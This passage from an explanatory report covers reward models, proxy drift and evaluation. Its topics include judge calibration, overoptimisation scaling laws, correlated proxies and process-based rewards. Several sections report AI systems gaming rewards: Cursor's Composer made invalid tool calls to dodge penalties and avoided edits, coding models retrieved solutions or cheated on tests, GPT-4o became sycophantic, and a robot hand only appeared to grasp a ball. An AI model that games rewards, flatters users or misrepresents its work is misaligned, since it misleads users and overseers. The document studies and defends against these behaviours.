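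### What intermediate scores add

The AI Clinician learned only from survival, while the vasopressin rule also learned from hourly measurements. When survival is the only reward, a patient's treatment may involve 20 decisions but produce one reward, so it is hard to tell which decisions helped. Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician and found a patient whose blood pressure stayed too low for hours while the policy recommended no treatment. They blamed this partly on the lack of short-term rewards. One patient in a rebuilt system is weak evidence about the original, as Komorowski and colleagues objected, but the general point about scarce rewards is sound.

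Komorowski and colleagues left out short-term measures on purpose. They cited trials in which aiming for better blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels did not improve survival and sometimes reduced it. They also wrote that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues that making the numbers look good may not be the best treatment.

The vasopressin study's reward gives credit for lower norepinephrine doses. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, so patients who receive it need less norepinephrine, and the reward therefore favours vasopressin whether or not it saves lives. According to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, two large trials confirmed that vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine but found no reduction in overall deaths. If survival is worth 100 points and death −100, one additional death per 100 patients lowers the average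 reward by 2 points. A drug that caused that death but raised the average by 5 points through better measurements would still look like an improvement.

Intermediate scores are most useful as predictors of survival, with weights learned from data so that a score that doesn't predict survival gets little weight. They can still fail as surrogates for survival when the policy changes. Kalimouttou and colleagues reported the estimated reward for each part separately, and the rule also did better when only death was counted. That is better evidence than the combined reward, though it comes from the same weighted records.

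Expert judgment can serve as a separate check. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) combines an estimate from held-out records with experts' ratings of the possible treatments for each case. Experts may share the habits of the doctors in the records, but they can spot a recommendation to leave a very sick patient untreated.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

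With language models, developers can avoid much of the weighting problem by having the new model answer the old prompts. The expensive part is judging the answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses a cheap automatic judge for all the answers and a small sample of trusted labels to correct its judgments.

#### Calibrating the scores

The method first uses the old model's answers to learn how the judge's score $S$ translates into the trusted label $Y$. It does this with isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls as the score rises. Suppose four equally common scores, from lowest to highest, have average labels of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.45. This keeps the overall average unchanged. A second version first combines the score with the answer's length, because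 judges tend to favour long answers.

The calibrated score $f(S,X)$, where $X$ is the answer's length, may be wrong for a new model that writes differently, even if the prompts are the same. Landesberg and Narayan therefore collect about 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new policy $\pi'$ and test whether

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[Y-f(S,X)] = 0.$$

If the mean residual differs significantly from zero, they recalibrate or decline to report a value for that policy. The test is less demanding than Prentice's fourth criterion because it checks only the average. A judge would pass if it scored short answers 0.1 too low and an equal number of long answers 0.1 too high.

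#### The comparison of 13 estimators

The main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies:

- a base model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters;
- a clone of it with a different random seed;
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters;
- the base model with a different system prompt;
- a deliberately unhelpful policy that gave confusing, low-quality answers.

The judge was a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per answer, rather than from people or delayed outcomes. Landesberg and Narayan tested 13 estimators in 16,250 runs, varying the sample size and the share of trusted labels. The table shows seven of the estimators. The typical error is on a scale from 0 to 1 and leaves out the unhelpful policy.

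| Method | Pairs of policies in the right order | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| New answers, raw scores | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| New answers, calibrated scores | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| New answers, calibrated with length | 94.4% | 0.026 |
| Old answers, raw weights | 38.3% | 0.160 |
| Old answers, stabilised weights | 47.1% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights and length | 94.1% | 0.026 |

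Calibration improved the estimated values much more than the ranking. None of the 95 percent confidence intervals from raw scores contained the true value, while about 95 percent of those from calibrated scores did, once the intervals allowed for errors in the calibration. The ranking was fairly easy, since four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful policy.

With 5,000 prompts and trusted labels for 5 percent of them, the method ranked 99 percent of pairs correctly. Not counting the residual tests, it cost about $4, compared with $55 for labelling everything with GPT-5.

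#### Why a healthy effective sample size did not help

Reweighting old answers ranked policies no better than guessing. The raw weights had an effective sample size below 1 percent of the actual sample size for every policy except the clone. The clone's was 26 percent when it should have been nearly 100 percent, so the computed probabilities were also unreliable.

Landesberg and Narayan then stabilised the weights by replacing them with smoother ones based on the judge's score. This raised the effective sample size to between 82 and 99 percent, but the ranking remained close to chance. At an effective sample size of 95 percent, the weights typically differ from their average by only about 22 percent, so the estimate is close to the old model's average whichever new model is being evaluated. This probably also explains the small typical error in the table, because the four ordinary policies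 had similar true values.

The researchers' own explanation is poor coverage, meaning that the old model rarely wrote the kind of answer that the new one usually writes. They define a region that contains a share $\alpha$ of the new model's answers, here 90 percent, and measure the share $\beta$ of old answers that fall in it. The standard error of a weighted estimate is then at least

$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

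where $\sigma$ is the smallest noise in the outcomes within the region and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two models distribute their answers there. Coverage was 80 percent for the clone but only 19 to 49 percent for the other policies. They advise against relying on old answers when it is below 70 percent. High coverage is not sufficient, however. For the larger model, $\alpha/\sqrt{\beta}$ is only about 2, while the reported loss of precision is a factor of 24, so most of the loss seems to come from differences within the region.

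The doubly robust estimator did no better than simply scoring new answers, because the old answers added almost no information.

#### The policy that failed the test

The clone, the larger model and the model with a different prompt all passed the residual test. The unhelpful policy clearly failed, with a mean residual of −0.31, which means the calibrated judge had rated its answers 0.31 too high on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan argue that the ranking was still valid because the policy's corrected value of about 0.48 was far below the other policies' values of about 0.75. But adding back the 0.31 gives an uncorrected value of about 0.79, which is above the others, so the ranking may depend on the correction.

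The test caught an extreme failure that a person would have noticed after reading a few answers. A separate experiment found a smaller failure on short programming tasks, where unit tests supplied the trusted labels. When GPT-4o mini judged its own code, the mean residual was −0.065, which suggests it rated its own work too generously.

Calibration can also fail when the mix of cases changes. In another experiment, one side won 30 percent of the comparisons used for calibration but 51 percent of those in the test data. The calibrated estimate was 14 points too low, while the Rogan–Gladen correction remained nearly unbiased. A retailer that calibrated its scores on a season with unusually many returns could make a similar error.

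#### What the retailer would need

Because GPT-5 supplied the labels in the main experiment, the results show that a cheap model's scores can predict an expensive one's. Both models come from OpenAI and may share preferences that people do not have. Returns are also harder to predict than another model's score for the same text, so the retailer should expect smaller savings.

The new assistant can answer old questions and a judge can score the replies, but no shopper will buy anything because of those replies. The retailer therefore has to offer the new version to some shoppers and wait 60 days before it can run the residual test. If single outcomes differ from their predictions by about 40 points, 100 outcomes give a standard error of 4 points, and the test will usually miss a bias of 5 points. Using all 400 outcomes from the new version would reduce the standard error to 2 points, and reducing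 it to 1 point would take 1,600 outcomes.

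## Why do ratings and outcomes come apart once a model is optimised?

A reward model that predicts returns well for one version of the assistant may do badly for the next, because training changes the replies it has to score. In the RLHS experiments, first ratings tracked the value of the purchase for one chatbot but not for the other. This problem is often summarised by Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Such proxy drift has at least four possible causes, which need different remedies.

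### Selecting high scores also selects errors

Suppose the assistant writes 100 replies to each shopper and shows the one with the highest score. The winner's curse applies here as it does in A/B tests, because the winning reply is often one that the reward model overrates. If the score is the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the expected quality of a reply with score $s$ is

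$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and scoring error each have a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 replies has an average score of 3.5 and an average quality of 1.8. With 1,000 replies, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The score overstates quality by more, but the replies still get better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that adds the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so it does even less harm.

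### Replies where nobody checked the score

A reward model learns from the starting policy's replies. If the longer replies are usually better, the model may learn to reward length itself, and training the policy then produces replies far longer than any a rater has seen. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies.

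A small calculation, adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), shows how a rare error can take over. The starting policy gives a good reply 49 percent of the time, a mediocre one 49 percent of the time and a bad one 2 percent of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score is 0.6 times the quality, plus 0.4 if the reply contains an apology, which only the bad one does. The scores are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training changes the probability of each reply to

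$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting probability, $r$ is the score, and a smaller $\tau$ means stronger optimisation.

| Optimisation | Share of bad replies | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| $\tau=0.1$ | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| $\tau=0.05$ | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| $\tau=0.02$ | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Under the starting policy, score and quality have a correlation of 0.82, so the reward model would have passed an ordinary check. Mild optimisation helps because it mostly replaces mediocre replies with good ones. Strong optimisation favours the reply that was too rare to affect that check.

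### Influence on the rater

A false claim can also raise a reply's rating if the rater believes it, as when a chatbot says that a television has 8K resolution when it does not. The rater has already seen and approved the reply, so collecting more ratings of similar replies would not reveal the error. Similarly, in an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball.

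Measuring the outcome helps if the policy has less influence over the outcome than over the rater. An assistant could still reduce returns by persuading unhappy buyers that returning a product is too much trouble, which would improve the retailer's 60-day outcome but leave its customers worse off.

### Changes in the world or the raters

The relationship between ratings and outcomes can change even if the policy stays the same. Buyers return more gifts after the holidays, and shoppers who are used to good AI advice may give fewer stars for the same reply. Similarly, in cancer trials, better later treatments weakened the link between tumour growth and survival.

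The retailer can separate this cause from the others by keeping a random group of shoppers on the old version. If predictions become too high for both versions, something outside the assistant has probably changed. If they become too high only for the new version, the new replies are probably the cause.

### The overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as optimisation becomes stronger. Human labels would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either with reinforcement learning or by picking the best of $n$ replies, and recorded the gold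 score.

They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new policy's replies. For the best of $n$ replies, it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold scores closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

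| Method | Distance at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best of $n$ | $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |

For example, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=2.5$, a KL of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 replies. Beyond that, the gold score falls as the proxy score rises. The best-of-$n$ formula, chosen using data up to $n=1{,}000$, correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

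Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Proxies of any size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. A KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

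They also calculated the possible gain from collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model during optimisation. If the policy covers the same total distance in $k$ equal stages, the formula predicts an additional gain of $\beta d\log k$. At the peak of a single run the score is $\beta d$, so four stages would more than double it. They did not test this prediction, which assumes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every stage. Fresh labels also don't help much against influence on the rater, because new raters believe the same false claims.

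The gold model stood in for the rater, so these curves show how a reward model diverges from ratings. They don't measure the additional gap between ratings and outcomes, which Gao and colleagues name as their study's main limitation.

### The curves in later work

Quality can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Quality can also improve steadily or decline from the start, depending on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

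Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move given the amount of preference data. They prove, for a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the limit on the KL divergence. Raising $K$ far above $\log M$ therefore brings risk without further gain. In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80 percent for $\sqrt M$. Plain $\log M$ did almost equally well (99.0 percent).

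Under this rule, increasing the number of comparisons from 400 to 10,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 24 percent. The tests involved only selecting among existing replies and reweighting them, without human raters or reinforcement learning. The rule also applies only to a shortage of labels, not to labels that are consistently wrong.

#### Rubrics and legal questions

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when a language model scores answers against written criteria. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap judge to score its answers. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded the model's answers to a separate test. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score rose to 72 percent by step 600. On science questions,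 the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

Their remedy leaves out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion always earns a reward. This raised the average score late in training from 28.2 to as much as 30.1 percent on the medical test and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on the science test. Science scores still fell at least 16 points from their peak, so the method slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Stopping training at the peak would have worked better on both tests, but a developer can find the peak only by paying to run the stronger judge.

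In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model learned to write longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. After training, 141 of its 320 test answers changed from right to wrong, and only 4 changed from wrong to right. The correlation between proxy and true reward, measured over a moving window, stayed near zero. Tracking this correlation would be a useful way to detect the problem, but it requires the true answer for every case in the window.

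### Correlated proxies

If every imperfect proxy fails when optimised hard enough, developers need a definition that separates reasonable proxies from useless ones. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward under a starting policy is $r>0$. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the starting policy.

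One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times, so it is a reasonable proxy for them. But a policy trained on average speed made the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, which let traffic on the motorway move faster while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The remedy is to stay close to the behaviour for which the correlation holds. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance with the chi-squared divergence,

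$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}-1\right],$$

which grows much faster than KL when the new policy does things that the old one rarely did. They prove that

$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation under the starting policy. The developer therefore maximises the proxy minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda=\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A weaker correlation requires a larger penalty. The guarantee covers only policies that never do anything the starting policy could not have done.

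In the example with the three replies, the correlation of 0.82 guarantees that quality rises by at least 0.058 for $\tau=0.1$, and the actual gain is 0.075. For $\tau=0.02$, the guaranteed minimum change falls to −0.30, which no longer rules out a loss, and quality drops by 0.27.

For tasks with many steps, $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ refer to how often each policy reaches a situation and takes an action there. A slightly lower insulin dose every hour is a small change in each action but can lead to very different blood sugar levels. The table shows the true reward in four simulated tasks, where higher is better.

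| Task | Starting policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic measures | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every policy trained without a penalty ended up far worse than the one it started from. The chi-squared penalty clearly helped with insulin, but for the language model its advantage over the usual KL penalty was small. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the size of each penalty using the true reward, which a developer would not have.

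In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead train the policy for the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. This gives a sharper guarantee and better worst-case results, but the developer still has to choose $r$, and they report that there is no principled way to do so. The retailer could estimate $r$ from its audited chats, but only for the model version that produced them.

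### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

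OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

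Before release, automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It launched the model despite their doubts because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from OpenAI employees. Users in the A/B test preferred this version and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to continue the conversation and to praise the user. The version OpenAI restored was also somewhat sycophantic, but the company wanted to keep its gains in mathematics and coding.

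The daily return rate measures what people do rather than what they say, but it was still misleading. How often people return is a poor outcome measure if they come back for the flattery. The investigation found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. These cases do not show that this update, or ChatGPT itself, caused the crises, but neither ratings nor return rates would have revealed them.

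Several causes probably acted together. Flattery influenced the raters, and the new reward gave their ratings more weight. Many more people were also asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and OpenAI had not prioritised this use in its tests. The company published neither the reward weights nor an experiment without the thumbs data, so outsiders cannot tell how much that data contributed. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

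### Cursor's five-hour updates

Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, trains its coding model Composer on the reactions of live users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model, runs a set of tests and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the current version, which reduces the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

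In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. Cursor gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals. The gains are small, but the first reflects whether users kept the model's edits, which is closer to an outcome than a rating is.

#### Broken tool calls and avoided edits

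Cursor's model Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its reward. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1. On a task with a 30 percent chance of success, a real attempt has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid call brings no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

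This is the selective-labels problem, made harder because training changed which records were missing. A bank's repayment records, by comparison, are missing for the same reasons every year.

The second problem was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes. Part of its reward came from the code it wrote, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking them. Cursor noticed that the share of replies with edits was falling and changed the reward function until the share stabilised, but it does not give the new formula.

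The share of edits that last can mislead for the same reason. If a model makes 80 edits in 100 requests and 60 of them last, its success rate is 75 percent. If it then makes only the 40 easiest edits and 36 last, the rate rises to 90 percent, but users get 24 fewer lasting edits. Dividing by requests instead of edits avoids this error.

Cursor later added more direct feedback when training Composer 2.5. It inserted a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the model had made a mistake, then trained the model towards what it would have done with the hint. This targets one bad tool call among hundreds, which a single reward for the whole session cannot do.

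#### What users notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with cheating, because they are trying to get work done and will object when it fails. This is plausible for failures that users see quickly, and Composer usually gets feedback within an hour. The argument is less convincing for code that works today but needs repair later. In the study of code survival, lines that were later changed lasted a median of about 40 days, and a five-hour cycle can produce 192 versions of a model in that time.

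In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said that the company was shortening the cycle for now but would have to lengthen it as the model took on longer tasks. Cursor expects feedback on these tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work.

### How long would the retailer take to notice?

Suppose the retailer audits 10 random purchases a day and records the residuals. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 in the mean residual, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If single residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, it needs

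$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.4^2}{0.05^2}\approx 500$$

outcomes. Collecting 500 purchases takes 50 days, and the last of them needs another 60 days to produce an outcome, so the answer arrives after about 110 days.

| Shift to detect | Outcomes needed | Days at 10 a day | Days at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 125 | 73 | 63 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 110 | 70 |
| 0.02 | 3,140 | 374 | 123 |

A bigger audit shortens the time needed to collect data, but it doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes. In 110 days, a company that updates its model weekly releases about 16 versions, and one that updates every five hours can release 528. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, an average of one every 73 days, which is still less than 110 days.

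The calculation also assumes that the retailer knows the old mean residual exactly. If it has to estimate that mean too, it needs about 1,000 outcomes from each period. With only 400 old outcomes, the estimate of the old mean would be too uncertain for the retailer to reach an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.05, however many new outcomes it collected.

#### Slower updates

The retailer could keep each version for 110 days, so that the audit measures a single version rather than a mixture. A version that runs for only a week supplies 70 outcomes, enough to detect a shift of about 0.13 but not one much smaller. Slow updates also delay real improvements, so they make most sense for changes to the reward itself, such as a new signal or weight, rather than for fixes such as correcting a wrong product description.

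#### Limits on policy change

A limit on KL or chi-squared divergence lets the retailer update more often while staying near the behaviour it has audited. It should measure the distance from the last audited version rather than last week's, because small weekly changes can accumulate. If distances $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ add up across updates, as Gao and colleagues assume, 16 weekly updates with a KL of only 0.1 each can lead to a total KL of $(16\times\sqrt{0.1})^2\approx 26$.

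Even a tight limit on how much the policy can change does not guarantee that ratings will keep tracking outcomes. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the logged KL was still below 0.01. The size of this early drop is uncertain because the sample was small, but a much larger test after training confirmed the decline. Limiting the policy also does not stop ratings and outcomes from diverging because of changes in the world.

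#### Faster intermediate outcomes

The retailer could count returns within 10 days instead of waiting for 60. Under the pattern of returns assumed earlier, a rise in all returns from 20 to 25 percent would mean a rise in early returns from 8 to 10 percent. Detecting such a small change takes about 1,440 purchases. At 10 purchases a day, the test would take 154 days, including the 10-day wait, which is longer than with the full outcome.

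Early returns help only if the retailer can count them for many more purchases. With 200 purchases a day, it would have an answer after about 17 days, compared with 63 days for the 60-day outcome. The early count is also a proxy, because it would fall even if the assistant merely persuaded buyers to return products later. The retailer therefore still needs the full outcome to check that the two remain correlated.

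#### A permanent random audit

The audit should sample at random from all conversations, before any filtering. Cursor's broken tool calls would have stood out in such a sample. Each record should include the assistant's version and the conversation's probability of being selected. The retailer should keep these outcomes out of training.

Frequent checks need a stricter threshold. If the retailer tested each week's outcomes separately at the 5 percent level, it would have a 56 percent chance of at least one false alarm over 16 weeks with no real change. It could reserve the formal test for fixed dates and, in between, use simple counts that are available within a day, such as the length of replies, the amount of praise and the share of chats in which the assistant avoids a recommendation. These counts cannot show whether buyers are better off, but a sudden change is a good reason to read some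 chats and, if necessary, restore the last audited version before the 60-day outcomes arrive.

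## Should the outcome or the human judgment have the final say?

When ratings and outcomes conflict, a developer has to choose which to reward. Some researchers favour outcomes, because better outcomes are the purpose of the system and raters can only reward what they recognise as good. Others favour human judgment of each action, because a system rewarded for results may achieve them in ways nobody would accept.

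### The case for each side

Reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton argued for outcomes in a 2025 essay. Their main point, quoted in Antonelli (2025), in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience*, is that a system whose actions are judged in advance by experts runs into an "impenetrable ceiling" because it cannot discover strategies that the experts underrate. The usual example is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts and turned out to be excellent. A program that learned only from experts' opinions of its moves would probably not have found it.

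Ought (2022), a research organisation that developed AI tools for reasoning, argued the opposite. Many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a vaccine over decades, provide almost no outcomes to learn from, so people have to judge whether the work follows a sound process. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. Ought also expected capable systems to game any outcome measure if that was easier than doing the task well. It conceded that training a whole system on one measure almost always gives better results on that measure.

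Go is an unusually favourable case for trusting outcomes, because winning is the goal itself. Most measured outcomes are proxies for the goal. A hospital's death count, for example, falls if the hospital transfers dying patients elsewhere. Move 37 shows that human judgment can miss a strong move, but it is weak evidence for trusting an outcome that a system can manipulate.

Much of the recent evidence of such manipulation comes from coding models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes Cursor's review of 731 attempts at coding tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. An AI auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests.

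The evidence is less clear on how general the problem is. Rogero cites studies with conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more often. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, and reports that getting models to cheat through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat also became more deceptive in other situations. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a replication with open models in which the cheating was consistent but the wider misbehaviour was not. Most of this evidence concerns automatic tests, so it provides little information about slower outcomes such as survival.

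### Rewarding steps or final answers

Researchers first compared the two approaches in mathematics, where the final answer is the outcome and people can judge each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a language model on school word problems. Some versions learned from whether their final answers were right, and others learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, then chose one by majority vote or with a reward model trained on final answers.

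| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training led to similar final answers, but models trained only on answers more often reached them through faulty reasoning. The figures in the last column are uncertain because raters disagreed about many steps. The 19.8 percent figure, for example, would be 8 percent if both raters had to find an error and 32 percent if one was enough.

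The reward model had learned only from final answers, yet its scores agreed more closely with human labels for the reasoning steps than with the labels for the final answers. Uesato and colleagues then trained the language model with a reward model of this kind instead of the answers, and faulty reasoning fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. On these problems, a reward model trained on outcomes gave a better training signal than the outcomes did.

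Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to harder problems. Their reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities, so three steps at 0.9 give a solution a score of 0.73. When it chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, it chose a correct one 78.2 percent of the time. On 234 newer questions in science and mathematics, it was right 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers. The study used the reward models only to choose solutions, not to train a policy.

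Human labels for steps are expensive, so later researchers produced step labels automatically. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four methods that use Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model continues from a step many times. If 8 of 10 continuations reach the right answer, the step gets a score of 0.8. These labels are therefore based on outcomes. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that a developer can train a step-level reward model without collecting step-level feedback.

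*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that nobody can say for certain whether a single action by an agent was correct, so developers have to estimate this from eventual outcomes. It also warns that a policy can game models trained to judge individual steps, as it can game other reward models. Some researchers now train these step judges with formal verification tools instead of human labels.

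The choice between rewarding steps and rewarding answers has therefore become less clear-cut. A reward for each step may still depend on later results. Even if it does not, ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards, so an early step gets credit for what follows.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that removes this credit. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It is meant to prevent plans in which one action sets up an undeserved reward for a later one. For each action:

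1. The agent acts, for example by writing tests for a program.
2. An overseer forecasts how useful the action will be and gives it an approval score, without observing its later results.
3. The algorithm trains the agent on this score plus any immediate reward for the action.
4. The agent takes its next action, whose reward does not count towards the previous one.

With $r_i$ for the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$ for the discount on later rewards, the two methods maximise

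$$\text{ordinary: } r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots \qquad \text{MONA: } r_i^I+r_i^A,$$

where $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ the approval score. Optimisation looks only one step ahead, while the overseer's forecast covers the longer term.

#### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same feedback in each experiment. The only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

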